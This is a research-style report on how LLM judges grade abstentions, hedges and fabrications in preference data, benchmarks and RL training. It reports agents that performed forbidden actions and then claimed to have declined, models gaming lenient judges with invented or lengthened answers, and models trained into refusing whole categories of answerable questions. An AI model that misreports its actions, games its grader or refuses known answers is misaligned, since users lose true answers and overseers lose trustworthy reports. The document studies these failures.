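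Hedges help people when they are deciding whether to use an answer, which is a different task from rating one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants trivia questions with only the start of an AI assistant's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of plain and emphatic replies, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones. A fabricated date stated plainly would therefore probably seem as trustworthy as one introduced with "I'm certain".

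In a longer version of the game, participants saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored zero for looking up the answer themselves. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

Another group saw five confidently wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% later, when the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy again. A group that saw five right answers with unnecessary hedges did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Too much confidence therefore did more lasting damage than too much caution, yet a reward model that favours unhedged answers would encourage too much confidence.

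### Asking clinicians both questions

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers to medical questions without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. They cast 26,804 votes for the answers they preferred. The same clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or below indicating a clinically meaningful failure.

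For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had enough information on both answers to compare the vote with the ratings. The table, calculated from the rates they report, shows how the clinician who voted rated the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Ratings on two of the criteria were available for only about three-quarters of these comparisons.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
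|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 39% to 46% of votes went to an answer with no advantage on a given criterion, and 19.8% to an answer with no advantage on any criterion. In most of these cases, the two answers were rated equally. Clinicians rarely voted against their own ratings, and when they rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. The votes are therefore misleading mainly where clinicians preferred one answer but rated both equally safe.

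This agreement may be inflated, because a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate. A fabrication that the clinician fails to notice could both win the vote and receive a high accuracy rating.

Presentation probably decides many of the ties. The researchers predicted votes from different sets of features, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no predictive value. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, while accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. The paper concludes that surface features slightly outweigh safety, but all the features together scored only 0.731, so the two sets overlap heavily. Completeness is also partly a safety feature in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous.

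Winning answers tended to be longer, even though clinicians found accuracy failures in 49.6% of the longer responses and 24.1% of the shorter ones. Difficult cases probably call for longer answers, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that length causes errors.

A model's popularity also did not reliably indicate its safety. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in the votes, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models in the main results table, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is practically zero. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table. The models answered different mixes of cases, so these rankings are weaker evidence than the votes and ratings of individual clinicians.

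The study reveals little about how clinicians judge abstentions. In the analysis by case length, the models abstained in 0.16% of responses to short cases and never for long ones. Refusals and advice to seek further care barely predicted votes, so Elhassan and colleagues infer that attitudes to such caution contribute little to the gap between preference and safety. But these responses were so rare that they could hardly have affected the overall result, even if clinicians strongly disliked them.

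### Changing what raters reward

People who collect preference data can tell raters how to treat honest uncertainty. The annotation prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has an honesty scale that ranks "I don't know" below a confident correct answer but above a wrong answer, confident or not. On this scale, the abstention about the album would score higher than the fabricated November date, provided the rater recognised the date as false.

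The prompt has a separate scale for following instructions, and a low score there could offset what an abstention gains for honesty. If the final preference combines the two scores, the outcome depends on their weights.

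## What judge errors do to benchmarks that credit abstention

How much a judge's errors distort a benchmark depends on the judge's task. When the judge sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, the benchmark's designers decide how much an abstention is worth. When it rates responses from 1 to 10 or picks the better of two, the judge largely decides how much "I don't know" is worth. Judges are mostly good at sorting, although a lenient one can still reverse a ranking.

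### What "I don't know" earns

Abstaining earns nothing on most well-known benchmarks. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine count a response only as right or wrong, so an abstention scores the same as an error. Language models do at least some of the grading on three of those nine, and they may occasionally give a wrong guess a point.

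The tenth benchmark is WildBench, where a judge rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues list it as giving partial credit for abstentions, but they take its rubric to imply that "I don't know" may score below a "fair" response that contains a hallucination. They based this on the rubric's wording and did not measure how judges apply it. Their reading fits the six ambiguous WildBench prompts that Zhang and colleagues examined, where a clarifying question lost to an answer five times.

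Three-way grading lets designers penalise errors more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say in *AA-Omniscience* that they wanted a score closer to a model's usefulness in practice. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. This is the rule with a penalty of 1, under which answering raises the expected score if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

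A benchmark with different labels can reward hedged guesses. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* has 3,000 questions about invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Its four labels are abstention, hedged answer, confident correct answer and confident wrong answer. One score measures the share of responses that abstain or hedge, and another measures the share that are not confidently wrong. "I think it was November 14" therefore gets the same credit as "I don't know" on both, while the SimpleQA grader would mark it as incorrect. Giving the album's correct date without a hedge would lower the first score. A model could get full marks on both by adding "I think" to every answer, although a third score measures calibration on the answers it doesn't hedge.

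Some benchmarks use the judge only to detect abstentions. AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and its judge answers "yes" if a response abstains and "no" if it doesn't. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of those questions on which the model abstained. The questions in *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) are about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and checked that none appeared in a very large body of text. They count any response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination.

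This design largely solves the problem of judges that don't know the answer. A judge doesn't need to know anything about "Methods in Intelligent Human" to see whether a model has given it a founding date. But a program that always abstains would get a perfect score on either measure. Kirichenko and colleagues also report precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones.

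A benchmark can also punish fabrication without rewarding abstention. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination. Handing in nothing presumably also scores zero, so a model with any chance of passing would still do better to try.

### What the net score changes

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score implies that it answered 22% wrong and gave a partial answer or none on the other 10%.

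Gemini 4 Carbon would rank well below Fable 5.1 on accuracy, but it leads on net score because it guessed much less and so made few errors. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of responses not marked correct that are wrong, rather than partial or not attempted. Carbon's rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

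Earlier models scored much lower. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at one time only five models scored above 0 and that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 13. Its accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate was 88%, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the rise from 13 to 54.

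The hallucination rate is also flawed, because it can rise when a model gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10% of questions it got neither right nor wrong. It would then be right on 78% and wrong on 22%, and its net score would rise from 46 to 56. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every response that wasn't correct would now be wrong.

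This affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the weights as 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for the non-hallucination rate. With these weights, the improved model would gain 1.0 point for accuracy and lose about 1.6 for hallucination. Unlike the net score, the index would fall, by about half a point, even though the model had learned more and made no new errors.

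### How accurately judges apply the labels

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement between judge and humans. GPT-5 graded answers to three kinds of question. For questions with one right answer or several acceptable ones, the judge saw the reference and marked each response correct, incorrect or refused. For ambiguous questions, such as "When was that building constructed?", it decided only whether the model had committed to an answer. A human annotator labelled 50 responses per model for each kind of question.

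The conditions were favourable for the judge. Goloburda and colleagues had told the models to answer in one short sentence with no explanation, which leaves few borderline cases, and the judge's prompt gave rules for some of those. A reply of "maybe X or Y" counts as incorrect unless both are right, and a reply that asks for clarification but also gives a concrete answer counts as an answer.

Other checks used longer or less tidy responses. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests answers to questions about statutes. Both use a judge to mark answers right or wrong. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to detect abstentions, as AbstentionBench does.

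| Study | Judge | What the judge decides | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | correct, incorrect or refused; one right answer | 98.0% |
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | correct, incorrect or refused; several right answers | 99.3% |
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | answer or request for clarification | 100% |
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | right or wrong | 92.7% |
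| *Beyond Case Law* | a language model | right or wrong | 88.3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | abstention or not | 88% |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | GPT-4o-mini | abstention or not | 84% |

Jung and Gonen validated their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differently. Four people decided whether each of 120 responses abstained. Jung and Gonen then compared the judge with each person in turn, checking whether it agreed with the other three at least as often as that person did. It did in all four cases, for a "winning rate" of 1.00. This means the judge was as consistent with the group as any of its members, not that it was always right.

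Overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and the difference matters more when a test deducts points for wrong answers. In *AMA-Bench*, the judge accepted 7 of 95 wrong answers and rejected 15 of 205 right ones, about 7% in each case. On a test that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, those two errors would almost exactly offset each other, and the confidence threshold for answering would stay at 0.50.

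The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* was much stricter. It accepted only 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of right ones, often because they were not specific enough, even though they were consistent with the facts. These error rates would raise the same threshold to 0.57. With a penalty of 9, even a model that was certain of its answers would score better by abstaining.

Judges also misidentify abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human annotator on 16 responses, 10 of which it labeled as abstentions when the annotator did not. A benchmark with such a judge would give abstention credit to some responses that answer the question.

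Small judges tend to make the opposite mistake. When *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) had models grade their own SimpleQA answers, smaller models often misclassified responses or underused the "not attempted" label when there was no valid answer. Chhikara therefore used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout, and a small human check gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. If a small judge marks "I don't know" as incorrect, a test that penalises errors will penalise an honest abstention too.

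Expressed doubt is harder to grade than correctness. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied agents that encounter evidence contradicting their beliefs. They point out that most agent benchmarks grade only the final answer, so an agent gets no credit for flagging a conflict. Their own scheme measures how often an agent that gets the final answer wrong tells the user it is uncertain.

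Three judges from different companies graded the agents' work. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.93 to 0.97 for correctness but 0.82 to 0.92 for whether an agent had noticed a conflict or admitted doubt. Human annotators also disagreed with one another, so no judge could match all of them. They agreed on 85.3% of final answers when deciding whether an agent had admitted doubt, and on 76.0% of intermediate steps when deciding whether it had noticed a conflict.

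The gap between 84% and 100% in the table probably has several causes. GPT-5 is a stronger judge than Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini, and it graded shorter responses. AbstentionBench also counts caveats as abstention, which leaves more room for dispute than counting only outright refusals. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so they don't show which matters most.

### How a lenient judge reverses a ranking

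An example made for this report shows how false acceptances can undo a penalty for errors. Two models answer 100 questions, and each model's score is its correct answers minus its wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, perfect judge | Score, half of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 45 |

With a perfect judge, model B wins easily because it abstains where model A guesses wrongly. If the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, each accepted error adds 2 points to a model's score, because the model earns a point instead of losing one. A then gains 40 points and B gains 10, which puts A in the lead.

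At a false-acceptance rate of one half, the score equals the number of right answers, as on an ordinary accuracy benchmark. The two models tie at about 42%, the rate Gemma-3-12B showed on the ReFACT answers without a reference. At the 7% that *AMA-Bench* found, B would still lead 36 points to 16.

The same arithmetic applies to real leaderboards. If the published AA-Omniscience results are correct and a more lenient judge regraded the same responses, Fable 5.1 would overtake Gemini 4 Carbon once the judge accepted about 23% of wrong answers. A good judge with a reference answer should accept far fewer, so the order of these two models looks fairly safe. The order of models with closer scores would be less secure.

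Misread abstentions do less damage in the example. If the judge marked a fifth of all abstentions as incorrect, B would fall from 35 points to 26 and A from 10 to 8. A would overtake B only if the judge misread more than 71% of them. But the error always lowers the more cautious model's score more, so it narrows the advantage that the penalty was meant to create.

Benchmarks that only detect abstentions are more robust to judge errors. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of abstentions and mistakes 10% of other responses for abstentions. A model that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions would score 74%, and one that abstains on 40% would score 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the order stays the same. Any judge that flags real abstentions more often than other responses will preserve the order, provided that its error rates are the same for every model.

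### Verdicts that the judge leaves open

Judges' error rates vary by model. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint on Research Square, examined 3,950 responses from five models to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The measured hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on how the scoring treated abstentions, policy refusals and responses the judge labeled ambiguous.

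The ambiguous verdicts seem to account for the whole range from 8.9% to 31.3%, since the judge rated 22.4% of responses ambiguous, which is exactly the difference. The researchers' method of counting abstentions and refusals apparently affected neither figure. The result is therefore mainly evidence about ambiguous verdicts, and only indirectly about credit for abstention.

Three annotators examined 100 of the ambiguous responses and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. Applying that share to all ambiguous responses gives the preprint's corrected hallucination rate of 26.1%, about three times the lowest figure. Because the sample had only 100 responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 28%. The correction also assumes that the judge's clear verdicts were all correct, so the 26.1% is an estimate, although the preprint calls it "ground truth".

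The judge called 34% of Llama 70B's responses ambiguous, but 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Suppose 77% of each model's ambiguous responses were wrong, and a benchmark gave ambiguous responses zero points, as it would an abstention. Llama would then avoid the penalty for about 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Claude for about 10. Applying the same rule to both models would therefore favour the one whose errors are harder to recognise.

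Changing the judge also changed the results. A second judge, a Claude model, labeled 13.7% of responses ambiguous. Across the two judges and three scoring rules, GPT-4o's hallucination rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%. The ranking of the models changed five times. A benchmark that has an "ambiguous" label, or that counts failed verdicts as "not attempted", should at least report how many of these cases each model has.

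### Agents that stop without saying so

A disputed category doesn't always affect the ranking. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other is nearly identical but contains a reason to stop, such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool. A model passes only if it acts on the first task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification on the second, so one that always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs.

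GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's final message declined the task. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program also checked the log for the action. The table shows what agents did when they should have stopped.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Took no harmful action and said it was declining | 59.9% | success |
| Took no harmful action but didn't say it was declining | 17.8% | failure |
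| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% | failure |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have declined | 2.6% | failure in most cases |

The silent stops in the second row are hard to score because they do no harm but leave the user without any explanation. Liu and colleagues rescored them as partial successes and found that the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same. Half credit would raise the average share of successful abstentions by about 9 points, so the choice affects the agents' scores more than their ranking.

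The scoring of ambiguous responses probably affected the ranking less in AgentAbstain than in TruthfulQA because such responses were proportionally fewer. In TruthfulQA, they were more than twice as common as clear hallucinations, so how they were scored could easily outweigh real differences between models. In AgentAbstain, silent stops were less than a third as common as successful abstentions. Their share was larger for some models, such as 37.6% of Kimi K2.5's runs, but the ranking still hardly changed.

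The fourth row shows the value of a check that doesn't depend on a judge. In 115 runs, the agent took the forbidden action or delivered the forbidden result and then told the user that it had declined. A judge reading only the final message would have passed all 115. The program that checked the log caught 98, and the other 17 were on tasks that asked only for information, so there was no action to check. A benchmark of factual questions has no such log, so when a model fabricates an album date, the reference answer is the only independent evidence.

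### When the judge picks a winner

In a pairwise ranking, no scoring rule limits what an abstention can cost. Artificial Analysis, for example, ranks models on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, by blind comparisons of their work. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If a model wins a share w of its comparisons with a rival, counting a tie as half a win, its rating is

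400 × log₁₀(w/(1−w))

points above the rival's, or below it if the result is negative.

A second example, also original to this report, shows what a preference against abstentions would do to such a rating. Two models are equally good whenever both answer. One of them abstains on 20% of prompts and loses 90% of those comparisons. Its share of wins is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42,

which puts it about 56 points behind. If it lost 70% of those comparisons instead of 90%, it would be 28 points behind.

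A gap of 56 points is large enough to matter, since GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 29 points in an Elo ranking that *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes.

The abstaining model deserves to be behind if its rival answers nearly all of those prompts correctly. But suppose the rival answers only 40% correctly and fabricates the rest. A judge that ranked errors below abstentions would give the abstaining model 60% of those comparisons and 52% overall, a 14-point lead. The actual judge's preference for an attempt would then have lowered the more honest model by 70 points relative to its rival.

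Such a ranking is also harder to correct afterwards. Ravikumar could apply new penalties to old SimpleQA results because the labels recorded how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained. A table of wins and losses doesn't contain that information, so someone would have to label the original responses before applying a different rule.

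## What models learn when a judge supplies the reward

A judge's mistake in training changes the model, which may then behave differently on questions the judge never graded, whereas the same mistake in a benchmark makes only one score wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Yue and Vance's November 2026 preprint, which reports 814 training runs on short factual questions. Models trained with lenient judges kept guessing, while those trained with strict judges learned to refuse whole categories of questions they could answer.

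### From verdict to training signal

Yue and Vance used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness that the responses differ, and the grader gives each response a reward. A program calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards are the program's only information about which answers are true.

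Suppose a model responds to the question about *Cry Pretty* eight times, abstaining three times and giving a false date five times. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. The table, calculated for this report, shows the advantages if the judge rejects all five dates and if it accepts two.

| Response | Judge rejects all five dates | Judge accepts two dates |
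|---|---|---|
| False date, accepted | none | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | +1.29 | +0.16 |
| False date, rejected | −0.77 | −1.12 |

The judge's two mistakes remove most of the incentive to abstain, and training now reinforces the two accepted dates most strongly. If the judge accepted a third date, the average reward would exceed 0.5 and training would make abstaining less likely.

Even when the judge's verdicts are correct, training doesn't encourage abstention if abstentions and errors get the same reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group of two responses, one an abstention and the other a fabrication. If everything except a correct answer gets −1, both responses are average for the group and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention gets 0 instead, it is above average and becomes more likely. In their runs, the two-value reward soon reduced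 abstentions to almost none.

The method can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with a reward for correct answers alone, which eliminated its abstentions. They then switched to a reward that favours abstaining on questions the model can't answer, but the model still never abstained, because no group contained an abstention to reward. Conversely, if a model abstains every time, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. In 31 of Yue and Vance's 814 runs, the model ended up abstaining on at least 95% of new questions.

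### How Yue and Vance set up their runs

Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models from 2024. Each run used 750 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works. The grader assessed eight responses to each question, and each question came up about five times. They then tested the model on roughly 750 other questions.

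The rewards were the same as in the example (1, 0 and 0.5), which set the intended confidence threshold at 50%. A program identified abstentions by their wording, so the judges never graded "I don't know". The study therefore measures the effects of the judges' errors in grading answers, not the effects of any bias against abstentions.

Five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters judged answers without seeing a reference answer. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate exceeded a threshold, 0.5 by default. Yue and Vance also raised the thresholds until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. For comparison, they used the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a reference, and one of the small judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the reference in its prompt.

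The table shows Llama's results on new PopQA questions. The score applies the training rule to the true correctness of each answer, so a model that answered everything correctly would score 100 and one that always abstained would score 50. Untrained Llama scored 80.7. The last column gives the share of capitals of former states that Llama knew before training and refused to name afterwards.

| Grader in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Known capitals refused |
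|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, default threshold | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepting 50% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepting 35% | 38% | 0% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 judge with reference | 80% | 9% | 11% | 85.9 | 0% |
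| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81% | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Llama's own majority vote | 73% | 7% | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

An answer counts as right if it matches the answer key or if Sonnet, in a separate check, judges it correct. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of the items they could settle. Sonnet may still look slightly better as a grader than it is, since it also helped decide which answers counted as right.

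### A lenient judge teaches the model to answer everything

At its default threshold, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers. On PopQA, it accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the confidence threshold for answering is about 3% under the formula derived earlier. Llama did learn to answer almost everything. After training with the judge, it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

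The difference was larger for Qwen2.5, which could answer fewer of the questions correctly. It gave 31 wrong answers per 100 questions after training with the judge and 10 after training with the key. Training with the judge barely changed its score, from 65.3 to 65.5, while training with the key raised it to 71.4.

On familiar questions, training with the lenient judge mostly failed to teach abstention. On 2,569 harder PopQA questions, it lowered Qwen2.5's score from 40.1 to 34.3 and Llama's from 32.6 to 31.1. A model that always abstained would have scored 50.

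When a model can abstain, the kind of error a judge makes matters as much as the number of errors, so the judge's overall accuracy doesn't predict these outcomes well. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. But the error rates in Yue and Vance imply that the Qwen3.5 judge graded about 82% of Qwen2.5's PopQA answers correctly at its default threshold and about 80% at a stricter one, where it accepted half of them. Training with the default threshold raised Qwen2.5's score by 0.2 points, and training with the stricter one raised it by 5.1, excluding one run of six that ended in total abstention. The judge accepted 33% of wrong answers at the default threshold and 5% at the stricter one.

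This is why someone training a model with such a judge would want to make the judge stricter. Asking for strictness in the prompt did little. The judge still accepted 68% to 76% of answers when told to say yes only if it was certain that the answer was fully correct. In most runs with a higher reward for abstaining, the increase did not make up for a lenient judge.

### A strict judge removes a category

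A stricter threshold makes the judge reject more right answers. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a judge that accepts only about 35% of them must reject more than half of the right ones. Often the judge has the knowledge to recognize these answers as right but rates them below its threshold. At this setting, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted only answers that it rated above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer to which it gave a 0.96 probability of being right.

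The 750 PopQA training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained model for the capitals of 270 former states that had not come up in training. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training. After training, it refused to name 98% of those 187, including Rome for the Roman Empire, Vienna for Austria-Hungary and Belgrade for Yugoslavia. In the same test, it refused to name only 1% of the 65 capitals of present-day states.

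Llama had not forgotten the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", 94% of the refused capitals came back right.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. Llama refused about half of the former-state capitals when an answer key with random rejections made it abstain about as often overall. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the rejections of a fairly lenient judge and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The judge accepted as many answers as the key. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is the average of three runs. The highest refusal rate with the answers accepted was 13%, and the lowest with them rejected was 79%. This is strong evidence that the verdicts caused the refusals.

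The trained model can also be more extreme than its judge. OLMo-2, a strict judge, rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so the judge's difference in confidence between the two kinds of question had become close to a rule for when to refuse.

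Answer keys can cause similar problems. String matching against the Natural Questions key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that Sonnet judged correct. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen2.5 runs ended with the model abstaining on every question.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

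Of the 750 questions in the ordinary PopQA test, only 11 asked for a former state's capital that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would lower accuracy and raise the abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points each, changes too small to notice easily.

Averages also hide which kinds of question a model abstains on. Across all datasets, models trained with the strictest judges abstained on 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answers, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. The judges concentrated these abstentions in the kinds of question whose answers they tended to reject, but did not increase the total.

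A moderately strict judge can therefore produce good overall results while leading the model to refuse many questions of one kind. When the Qwen3.5 judge accepted as many answers as the key did, Llama made a third as many errors as it did with the default threshold and scored almost as well, but it refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals. The five runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so the loss is hard to predict for any one run.

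Training with the strict judges also affected a category besides former states. Yue and Vance noticed that these judges rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so they tested the trained models on new questions of this form that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. Models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of them, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Overall results don't reveal this loss either. Finding it requires sorting the questions a model could answer before training by kind and checking how many of each kind it now refuses.

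A panel of judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states for Qwen2.5 and 10 of the 12 for Llama. After training with this vote, Qwen2.5 lost 85% of the capitals it had known and Llama lost 95%.

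This result applies to strict panels. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. If Yue and Vance had tightened it only until it accepted as few wrong answers as the single judges did at the 50% setting, it would have rejected two to four of the twelve answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a model with this looser panel, but it might have preserved more of the category.

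### What carries over to new questions

For each kind of grading error, Yue and Vance divided the effect on new questions by the effect on the training questions. A ratio of 0 means the effect did not carry over to new questions, and 1 means it carried over in full.

| The grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked without any pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges would reject | 0.09 |
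| Rejecting right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

When a grader accepted a wrong answer that the untrained model gave only occasionally, that answer became the model's final one in 21% to 26% of cases, compared with 0.5% when the grader rejected it. Single verdicts had little effect on the model's answers to other questions. A judge that accepts November 14 as the date *Cry Pretty* went Gold may teach the model that date without making it invent a particular date for another album. But from many such verdicts, the model can learn the general lesson that answering is rewarded.

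Correct verdicts had the same limitation. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version. The untrained version answered every question 32 times and abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least, with the number of abstentions set to match the trained model's. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below their untrained versions on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. Training mainly taught the models to act on their existing uncertainty in one attempt instead of 32.

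The form of an answer carries over to new questions much more easily, because a model can use the same form for any question. In all eight runs that tested this, models trained with a grader that accepted wrong answers of five words or more wrote longer answers to new questions. In an extreme case, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

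A judge's preference for a particular form of answer is not always harmful. Training with the OLMo-2 judge taught Llama to answer Natural Questions in full sentences, with answers about twice as long as before. After training, Llama correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

Confidence also depends partly on wording. A model can shorten "I think it was November 14" to "It was November 14", and it can drop the hedge from any other answer in the same way, so a judge that favours the plain version would probably teach the model to leave out hedges everywhere. Yue and Vance did not test this because their models had to reply in a few words.

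GRPO could magnify a judge's slight preference. Suppose a model gives the right date in eight responses, four plain and four hedged, and a judge scores the plain ones 9 out of 10 and the hedged ones 8. GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the plain responses an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1. Scores of 10 and 1 would produce the same advantages, because the division removes the size of the gap. A judge that uses confidence only as a tie-breaker, as in PolyJudge-Uncertain, could therefore affect training as much as one that strongly prefers confidence whenever the responses are otherwise tied.

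Abstentions are even easier to recognise, since "I don't know" reads the same after every question. A judge that scored abstentions below fabrications would therefore probably make a model abstain less on all questions, not just those it was trained on.

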